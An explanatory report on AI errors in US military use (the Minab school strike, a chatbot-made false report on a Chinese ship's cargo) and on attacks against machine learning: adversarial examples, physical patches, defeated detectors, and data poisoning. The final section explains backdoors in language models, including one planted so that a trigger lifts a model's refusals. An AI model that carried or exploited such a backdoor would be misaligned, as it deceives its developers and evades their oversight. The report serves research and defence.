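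These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's sources could accept that people relied too much on software, which is a human failing, and still deny that a program mistook a school for a base. Whether the strike would have happened without Maven is still in dispute. The database entry was wrong before Maven existed as a targeting platform, and an officer planning by hand from the same database would have found the same label.

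But Maven also changed how many targets the military could process. A rough formula separates the two effects. If a force strikes N targets, a share w of the underlying entries is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then the expected number of mistaken strikes is

N × w × (1 − c)

With the 7% error rate from the earlier illustration, the formula gives 0.7 mistaken strikes for 100 targets if reviewers catch nine errors in ten. For 1,000 targets and equally good review, it gives seven. If the extra volume also means that reviewers catch only half the errors, it gives 35, even though the entries are no worse than in the first case. Semafor's sources were talking about the error rate (w). Bloomberg's list covers all three quantities, since a large attack raises the number of targets (N) and a short timetable with heavy reliance on software probably lowers the share of errors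 that reviewers catch (c).

The Washington Post reported that in the first 24 hours of the campaign, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates and the US hit more than 1,000 targets. Military Times, which cites those figures, also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Neither task tests whether the entry for a target is correct. A legally sound justification for striking an IRGC facility can still lead to a strike on a school if the building is wrongly listed as an IRGC facility. Claude's work in the campaign does not show that it helped select this site.

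EconoTimes goes further and attributes to Bloomberg a claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express, working from the same investigation, finds no proof in the published accounts that software chose the school on its own. Both outlets could be right, because software can recommend a target without making the final decision, but the claim that Maven recommended the school needs better support than it has so far. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Even if both men are right, the person who made the decision may have had only the false entry to rely on.

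Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the original data or the gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. The company has an interest in saying so, but the published facts about the database support its first claim. The second depends on what counts as a cause. Software that accurately displays a false entry has not malfunctioned, but showing the entry in the same interface as live video and fresh intercepts can make it look more thoroughly checked than it is.

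A published inquiry could settle some of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By mid-October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. But advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be released before the 3 November midterm elections.

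A Pentagon official, however, said the investigation was still going on. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times, so the deadline would not start to run while the Pentagon maintained that the work was unfinished. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, so most of what outsiders know about the alerts, the reviews and the role of AI comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their careers.

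### The report about the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) disclosed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Four anonymous sources told CNN about it, and one called it "entirely false". Even so, there may have been nothing wrong with the underlying records.

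Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives CNN's account of how the claim reached commanders:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about that intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo.
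4. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
5. The military made plans to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board.

The fourth step added no evidence, but it hid the fact that a chatbot had written the answer. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, and in a chat window they can see that they are reading a chatbot's answer. Once the analyst had put the answer in the usual format, it looked like every other report readers received. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate. They presumably assumed that an analyst had weighed the sources, because analysts normally do that for reports in that format.

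Accounts differ on who combined the sources. Most say the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it a mix of intercepts and public information, including details from the manifest. The analyst could have checked the answer line by line against material they had chosen, but may never have seen some of the material if the chatbot searched for it on its own. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so whether it had access to secret files is also uncertain.

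The claim also deserved more doubt than an ordinary one, because nuclear components are very rare cargo. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and a chatbot always recognises the real case but raises a false alarm on only one harmless manifest in 1,000. Out of 10,000 manifests, it would raise one true alarm and about ten false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 9% chance of being right. The analyst may have had earlier reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise that chance. But a reader who did not know that the identification came from a chatbot could not make this calculation.

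Officials stopped the operation shortly before the boarding, after they examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. It is unclear why they took a closer look. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says there is no information on which checks, if any, the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is therefore hard to credit a routine safeguard with stopping the operation. A required review may have caught the problem very late, or one sceptical officer may have asked where the claim came from.

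One source told CNN that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since AI tools became common. Other sources said the tools put analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, and officials said there was no single standard for checking what AI produces. The known cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so their number is a lower limit. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious falsehood about a military matter, 20 million prompts would produce 2,000 such answers.

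The news itself became slightly more definite as outlets repeated it. TechRadar's headline says the false report placed nuclear arms on board, but CNN described components of a weapons program. In Homeland Security Newswire's version, the components were intended for Iran, but CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

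### Inventing a falsehood and repeating one

A model can repeat a false record, for example by describing the Minab building as an IRGC facility because the database does. It can also invent a falsehood, such as reporting nuclear components in a manifest that lists none. These errors can look identical on a screen but require different checks.

A reader can catch an invented claim by comparing the model's statement with the material it was given. The analyst could have asked the chatbot which line of the manifest or which intercept identified the cargo, and then read it. If no such passage existed, or if it described something harmless, the error would have been plain. This check requires no further information about the ship. Software can do part of it by searching the sources for each claim in a summary and marking those it cannot find, but it may miss a subtle misreading.

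The same comparison cannot catch an error that a summary repeats from its source. A reader who checked a summary of the Minab target against the database entry would have found that the two agreed, and might have become more certain. Only evidence independent of that entry could have exposed the error, such as recent images, the analyst's note or the school's own website.

The chatbot may not have wholly invented its claim about the ship's cargo. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but CNN could not establish what the cargo was. The chatbot may have misread an industrial part that has both civilian and nuclear uses, or it may have repeated a false public post. Checking the manifest would have caught a pure invention and probably a misreading. It would have caught a claim repeated from a post only if the reader had gone on to ask why the manifest and the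 post disagreed.

An invented claim also becomes a false record once somebody files it. Suppose that a month after the ship report went out, another analyst asks a different chatbot about the same vessel. The chatbot finds the report and summarises it faithfully, citing an official document for every claim. If the analyst then writes a second report, a third user will find two documents that agree and may take them for separate confirmation, although both come from one mistaken answer. Cancelling the boarding did not in itself remove the report from recipients' files. To do that, the military would need a list of recipients, a way to mark the document as withdrawn, and a record of later documents that relied on it.

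Such a record is called provenance. For the ship, it would have needed only a short note that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it. For Minab, a list of authors and dates would have shown how old the classification was but could not have revealed the school.

### Where the correcting information was

Information that could have exposed each error existed before the military acted, and most of it was in the government's own files.

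| Information | Where it was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The wall, entrances and playground at Minab | Satellite images, going back almost a decade | Staff reviewed the building, but nobody changed its entry |
| The analyst's note of 2019 | A tool with no link to the targeting database | It never reached commanders |
| The school's website and social media posts | The public internet | There is no report that planners consulted them |
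| The age of the target records | The alerts that CNN's sources described | Commanders set them aside, according to those sources |
| The intelligence on the ship's manifest | Reporting from the command in Hawaii | Officials examined it only shortly before the boarding |
| The chatbot's part in the ship report | The analyst who used it | Officials discovered it only on a closer look |

Connecting databases would have helped most in the Minab case. If the 2019 note had been attached to the building's entry, anyone who opened the entry would have seen that the note directly contradicted the building's label. Connecting databases would have helped little in the case of the ship, where the chatbot apparently had the relevant intelligence but produced the wrong conclusion from it. Linking more databases could make that kind of error worse, because a false report would reach more users and programs.

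After the strike, Palantir reportedly built additional tools that recheck the original intelligence for inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers missed. Fakti.bg, citing Bloomberg, gives no test results. If the tools work, such a check was technically possible, but it might not have found the Minab error with the data Maven had in February. To find it, the tools would have needed access to the system that held the note, or fresh images and a program able to recognise a school.

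Some targeting experts hope for a simpler check that would compare target data with public services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. For a school with its own website, this might have taken a few seconds. However, public maps also contain errors, and outsiders can often suggest changes to them, so an army that knew of the check could get a barracks listed as a school. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to delay a strike until someone has looked at recent images of the site, but the map alone cannot establish what the building is.

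## Inputs altered to deceive a trained system

An enemy can deliberately cause errors as serious as those over Minab and the Chinese ship by altering a model's input, without touching the model itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial input or adversarial example. The change may be too faint for a person to see, or it may be a bright, metre-wide pattern on a vehicle that people would notice without mistaking the vehicle for something else.

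### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation, which a toy model can illustrate. The model takes in a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "launcher". A picture of the water truck scores −2, which the usual formula for two classes, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts into a launcher probability of about 12%.

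An enemy now changes every pixel by 0.01, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score, so the 10,000 changes together add 5. The score rises from −2 to +3, and the reported probability of a launcher rises from 12% to 95%. Digital cameras commonly record brightness in 256 steps, so each pixel has moved by two or three steps, which a person would hardly notice.

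In general, if a linear model has n inputs, its weights have an average size of m, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε, he can move the score by

ε × m × n

The limit on the change to each pixel stays the same in a larger picture, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same change to each input would have moved the score by only 0.05.

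The changes also have to push the score in the same direction. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the enemy achieved. Ordinary camera noise therefore does little harm, and developers who test a model with random noise learn little about how it handles a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly altered pictures of handwritten digits still misread 86% to 90% of deliberately altered ones.

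An attacker who has a copy of a deep network can calculate whether brightening a given pixel would increase or reduce the network's error, and then shift every pixel in the direction that increases it. On images of handwritten digits, this made one network wrong 89.4% of the time. The attack also raised the network's confidence in its wrong answers, to an average of 97.6%. The alterations were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

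Researchers still disagree about whether the linear explanation is right for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum near any picture. It found the opposite, with the network behaving less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews a rival explanation, that models learn features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A faint texture common in photographs of launchers would be one example. If this explanation is right, part of the problem lies in the training pictures, and a different network trained on them would probably learn the same fragile features.

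### What the attacker has to know

In the toy model, the enemy needed to know whether each weight was positive or negative. An enemy with complete knowledge of a model can carry out a white-box attack. An enemy without that knowledge can send the model many inputs and observe how its answers change, or train a substitute model, design an alteration that deceives it, and hope that the alteration also deceives the real model. Querying a military system is difficult because the enemy can't see the drone operator's screen, although he could park a painted truck in the open and see whether anyone attacks it. Training a substitute is probably more realistic.

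The think tank RAND measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier on a public collection of small photographs showing ten kinds of object. It classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, varying how much information the attacker had.

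| What the attacker has | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all its settings | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so every attack made the model nearly useless. Keeping everything secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, the photographs in the collection are much alike, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may have made the attacker's substitute model unusually similar to the real one. An enemy can easily photograph his own vehicles but may know little about the other side's cameras.

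They also tried two defences. One was to divide the training data among three models, use one, and replace it with another if its settings leaked. Each model learned from less data, and accuracy under the attack that used no inside knowledge fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. The other was to scramble each picture in a secret way before the model saw it. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

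### Patches, camouflage and decoys

All of those attacks changed the picture file directly, which an enemy can do only if he has broken into the network. Otherwise he has to change the scene itself. A brightness change of 0.01 would not survive printing, dust and sunlight, so physical attacks usually use a patch, which is a strong pattern confined to one area. The patch's designer calculates a pattern that works on average over many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

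Patches have worked at short range. An article published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes stickers on a road that made a Tesla's autopilot steer into the oncoming lane, and stickers on a speed-limit sign that made a car accelerate to 85 miles an hour in a 35-mile zone. A car's camera passes within metres of a sign at a predictable angle, whereas a drone may be much farther away, and the person who paints a truck to deceive it does not choose the drone's height or direction.

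Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre decal for vehicle roofs, using only colours they had confirmed their printer could produce, and tested it in simulated drone images. Against a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background, with the camera looking almost straight down, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres but in fewer than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference, with success rates between 11% and 17%.

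Patches work less well from greater heights mostly because the image has less detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and any finer detail in the pattern blurs away. Making one pattern work for every vehicle and view is also hard. On 24 selected images, patches that Shrestha and colleagues tailored to each image succeeded every time, while the single printable decal succeeded on ten. A demonstration on one carefully chosen picture can therefore make patches look much more effective than they would be in use.

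The same decal hardly affected four models that draw boxes around objects, beating a control decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. Anything placed on a roof covers part of the vehicle and may cause a few missed detections, so a study without such a control can mistake obstruction for a successful attack.

For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance corresponded to a height within the simulated range, and none of those attacks succeeded. One attack succeeded in a closer photograph outside that range. If the true success rate within the range were 13.3%, all 21 attacks would fail 5% of the time. So the test gives reasonable evidence that the rate is below 13.3%, but it can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%.

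Results on full-sized cars seem to favour the attacker more. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests on three cars, some with a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof and others with printed strips on the ground around them. Cameras filmed a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres, producing 7,351 frames. The tests measured the detector's confidence that an object was present at all.

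When Woo and Lee added the patterns to images digitally, the strips worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch. In the real street, the roof patch did better, and confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In some of the car-park tests, confidence stayed at half its normal level or higher. The attacker knew everything about the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. A lower confidence score does not always mean that the detector missed the car. The paper's table of physical results cites an earlier publication, so the filming may have taken place before 2026.

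Weather can harm the detector more than it harms the patch. Woo and Lee added artificial rain, snow, fog and lighting changes to their digital tests. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and naming them correctly, dropped from 56 to 34 on cars with no patch. The roof patch still reduced the detector's confidence by 64%, compared with 73% without these effects. Patches designed for such weather did not reduce confidence any further.

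Camouflage and decoys predate machine learning and require no knowledge of the model. A net over a launcher hides it from analysts as well as software. The camera records a good decoy accurately, and the mistake is assuming that anything that looks like a launcher is one. If an army has 10 launchers and sets out 40 convincing decoys, a classifier that labels all 50 as launchers, and nothing else, is correct in only 20% of its detections.

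A second type of sensor makes deception harder. A printed patch does not change a vehicle's radar echo, and a wooden decoy has no warm engine for a thermal camera to detect. The enemy can add metal and a heater to the decoy, but each addition costs money and has to be consistent with the others.

### RAND's case against alarm

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. They examined each sensor in turn in an imagined scenario where one side searched for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic, and the other side tried to hide it.

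Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep, with and without printed patches, through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three recognition models. Patches added digitally reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches interfered with recognition at 100 feet, where the software mistook the Jeep for two separate objects, but stopped working above roughly that height because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that deceiving an aircraft at a realistic distance might require a patch the size of a football field, which would be practical only for a target that seldom moves.

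They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the software would recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

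The 100-foot limit also depends on the equipment. Woo and Lee report a strong effect from 40 metres, or about 130 feet, and a camera with a longer lens would show both the vehicle and the pattern clearly from much higher. Distance is more likely to protect high-flying surveillance aircraft from these patterns than small attack drones, which fly close to their targets.

The radar test used simulated corner reflectors, pieces of metal a foot wide that appear as bright spots in a radar image. Reflectors on the vehicles reduced the recognition model's mean average precision from 57 to 32. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on images with reflectors, its precision recovered to 56. In practice, the bright spots might also attract attention to the vehicle the enemy wanted to hide.

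The clearest evidence for older methods came from audio tests. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A calculated alteration that listeners could not hear reduced its accuracy to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the calculated method was designed to deceive transcription software. It made one such program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but it failed when the team sent the sound by radio. The team acknowledges that newer methods had succeeded over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests.

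RAND's study also recommends combining sensors, but warns that a simple majority vote among them can fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona although it carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. The software also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a continuous record of each object and matching new readings to that record, whatever the object's current label.

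Someone who has broken into the network may have easier ways to do damage than calculating pixel changes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on US Air Force testing, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

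The study leaves decoys for later work, excludes alterations that an intruder makes inside the network, and tests only a few models. Alhajjar (2022) makes the opposing case to NATO in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, pointing out that armed forces want to use AI in places the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and ability to prepare such attacks. That is a good reason to expect attempts, but it does not show that a pattern will work from a distance, and most of his examples come from laboratories and civilian cars.

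### DARPA's programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has run two programmes on this threat. According to the CSET article, the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop a theory of defensible machine learning and to create and test systems based on it. GARD's researchers were also building a shared testbed so that different defences would face the same realistic threats.

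The second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on military systems already in use. According to DARPA, researchers usually test attacks in simulations or under tightly controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to establish a team of expert attackers to assess those risks. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different methods to do real harm.

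The test systems are an unmanned ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the attackers will need to consider several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about each system. SABER could therefore repeat RAND's comparison of attackers on equipment much closer to what soldiers use. It also brings in experts in computer intrusion, which RAND left out.

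The first exercise was to follow four months of planning and last nine months, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract. If planning began at about that time, the first exercise would end in early 2027. SABER does not seem to have published any attack success rates, and the Pentagon may well keep them secret.

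DARPA and RAND both observe that the success of these attacks in the laboratory has not carried over to the field. RAND takes this as a sign that the attacks are hard to carry out, while DARPA takes it as a sign that too few people have tried them on real equipment. RAND's tests support its view for roof patches seen from a distance. There is too little public evidence to say who is right about combined attacks on several sensors at close range.

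### Training on altered examples

A developer can also attack his own model during training and teach it the right answers. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are, adversarial training minimises the worst loss that a permitted change to each picture could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no element of δ is larger than ε

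Here δ is the alteration to the picture x, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. In each round of training, the developer searches for an alteration that increases the current model's error, then adjusts its settings to reduce that error. The search is approximate for a deep network, so a stronger attacker may find an alteration the training missed.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this approach to reduce one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the improved network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Progress on colour photographs has been slower. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the best accuracy then achieved against worst-case changes of 4/255 per pixel was about 79%. That figure is for the same ten-object collection that RAND used, without extra training data. Ordinary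 models had reached about 95% on the collection's unaltered pictures by 2017. Later methods may well have improved on the 79%.

Those changes are only four brightness steps out of 255. A model trained to withstand them may still fail against a patch that completely changes a small area. Tramèr also cites evidence that increasing resistance to one type of alteration can reduce resistance to another, and that robust training needs more data than ordinary training, which is a problem when photographs of enemy equipment are scarce. RAND's radar model recovered so well because its developers knew exactly what the reflectors looked like.

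Certified robustness methods prove mathematically that no change up to a given size can alter the answer, rather than searching for attacks that do. In the toy model, an attacker who may change each input by up to ε can move the score by at most ε × 0.05 × 10,000 = 500ε. The original score is −2, so the answer cannot change if ε is below 2/500 = 0.004, which is about one brightness step. The guarantee does not cover the enemy's change of 0.01.

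Exact calculation is usually too slow for a deep network, so certification methods calculate a cautious limit instead. Tramèr notes that these methods may fail to certify an answer that is secure. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. If the model mistakes an unaltered water truck for a launcher, the developer may be able to certify "launcher".

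### Why detectors of altered inputs fail

A system that could detect altered pictures could reject them or send them to an analyst, even if it couldn't classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from recent papers and found that an attacker who knew how a method worked could defeat it in every case. Some methods used a second network trained to separate natural pictures from altered ones, while others relied on statistical properties of the picture or checked whether blurring it changed the system's answer.

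Two of the second-network detectors caught at least 98% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about the detectors. To test an attacker who did know, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single system and searched for pictures that deceived both. They succeeded every time, and the alterations had to be only about 10% larger than before. This kind of detector is another model whose scores depend on the pixels, so the attacker can lower its score by the same method he uses to raise the classifier's score.

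The same approach did worse on colour photographs, even when the attacker did not know about it. It caught 70% of the altered pictures only by also flagging 40% of the unaltered ones, far too many for analysts to review.

A military could try to keep its detector secret. Carlini and Wagner considered this case too, by letting the attacker train a copy of the defence on similar data and design his alterations against the copy. Secrecy still has some value, because the attacker has to guess the method and gather the data, and the detector may catch an enemy who does not suspect it exists. But developers who test a detector only against attackers unaware of it will not know how it performs once the secret is lost.

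Tramèr offers a theoretical reason to be suspicious of detectors that seem to work too well. Suppose a detector is reliable up to some distance ε, so that it classifies the original picture correctly, and either classifies correctly or rejects every altered version within that distance. He proves that anyone with such a detector could, in principle, build a classifier that gives the right answer for every alteration up to ε/2:

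1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's answer, which must be correct.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts.
3. Use the detector's answer for that picture.

The search must succeed because the original picture is within ε/2 of the altered one, and the detector accepts the original. Any other picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for that picture must also be correct. Error-correcting codes work similarly. If a sender repeats every digit three times, sending 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group but correct only one.

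The search would take far too long on a real network for the proof to provide a practical classifier, but Tramèr uses the proof to check published claims. He argues that researchers have struggled to make robust classifiers mainly because they lack data, not computing power. A detector that implies a vastly better classifier is therefore hard to believe, even if that classifier would be slow. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

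The proof concerns worst-case alterations of a fixed size, when the detector must judge from the same altered input as the classifier. Software may still notice a clumsy patch, or detect an alteration by using information from another source. For example, painting a truck's roof changes the camera image but has little effect on the radar echo, so a program can check one against the other.

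## Poisoned training data and how it is found

In data poisoning, an enemy tampers with the training data so that the engineers unknowingly train an error into the model. By contrast, painting a pattern on a truck to fool the model doesn't change the model itself, so the enemy has to paint every truck he wants it to misidentify. A classifier that uses a single number is enough to show how poisoning works.

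The classifier measures one property of each vehicle, such as the strength of its radar echo, and places its boundary midway between the friendly and hostile averages. The engineers have nine friendly examples, all at 2, and hostile examples that average 8. The boundary is therefore (2 + 8)/2 = 5, and the classifier labels anything below 5 as friendly. An attacker adds one false "friendly" example at 22. This raises the friendly average to (9 × 2 + 22)/10 = 4 and moves the boundary to (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so the classifier now labels a hostile vehicle at 5.5 as friendly.

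An ordinary test could easily miss the change. If the test vehicles lie near 2 and 8, the classifier still gets all of them right, because its only new errors are between 5 and 6. The false example is much easier to notice, since no other friendly vehicle is near 22. A more careful attacker could also raise the friendly average to 4 with false examples at 7, but he would need to add six of them. The engineers could defeat both attacks by using the median, the middle value in an ordered list, instead of the average. The friendly median stays at 2 in both cases, so the boundary stays at 5.

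More genuine data also weakens this attack. With 999 genuine friendly examples, one false example at 22 moves the boundary by only 0.01, and the attacker needs 111 of them to move it by 1. He has to supply a tenth of the friendly data in either case. This is why researchers long assumed that large models would be hard to poison.

### Wrong labels, altered pictures and backdoors

The simplest way to poison a set of photographs is to mislabel some of them. A reviewer with enough time can catch this by comparing each picture with its label.

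Clean-label attacks defeat that check because the labels are correct. The attacker alters the pictures so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe several versions, including feature collision. In the case of a launcher that an enemy wants to pass off as a water truck, it would work as follows:

1. The attacker picks a photograph of the launcher.
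2. He takes ordinary photographs of water trucks and changes their pixels slightly, until a network's internal description of them (the numbers it computes before scoring the classes) is close to its description of the launcher.
3. He leaves the label "water truck" on them, which is what a person would call them.
4. During training, the model learns that internal descriptions of this sort belong to water trucks, and the launcher now falls among them.

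Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the altered pictures whose labels were correct.

With a backdoor, the attacker also chooses a trigger. He might add to the training data photographs of launchers with an orange square on the roof, all labelled "water truck". The model learns to recognise launchers as usual, but also learns to label anything with an orange square a water truck. The developers' test photographs contain no orange squares, so the model's accuracy looks normal. The attacker later paints orange squares on his launchers. The pattern can be simple because the model has been trained to respond to it. A plain square might therefore fool the model from a higher altitude than the patches RAND tested, whose details blurred with distance.

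Testers searching for the trigger don't know what it is. If it is a string of six letters typed into a language model, there are about 309 million possibilities, and trying one every second would take almost ten years.

### The 250-document study

The largest experiment on how much poisoned data a backdoor requires used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers normally trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest.

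The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. To make each one, the team took up to the first 1,000 characters of a genuine document, added the trigger, and then added 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

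They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = e^( −(1/n) × [ ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ ] )

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if the writer were picking each token from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of a successful attack.

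The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The poison made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

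This is very different from the toy classifier, where genuine examples pull the average back towards 2. A likely reason is that hardly any clean documents contain the trigger, so the model learns little from them about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

Two further experiments planted other behaviours. In the first, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger phrase appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Similar phrases mostly failed to cause the switch, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would have had little sign of being close.

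The second experiment tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The team taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

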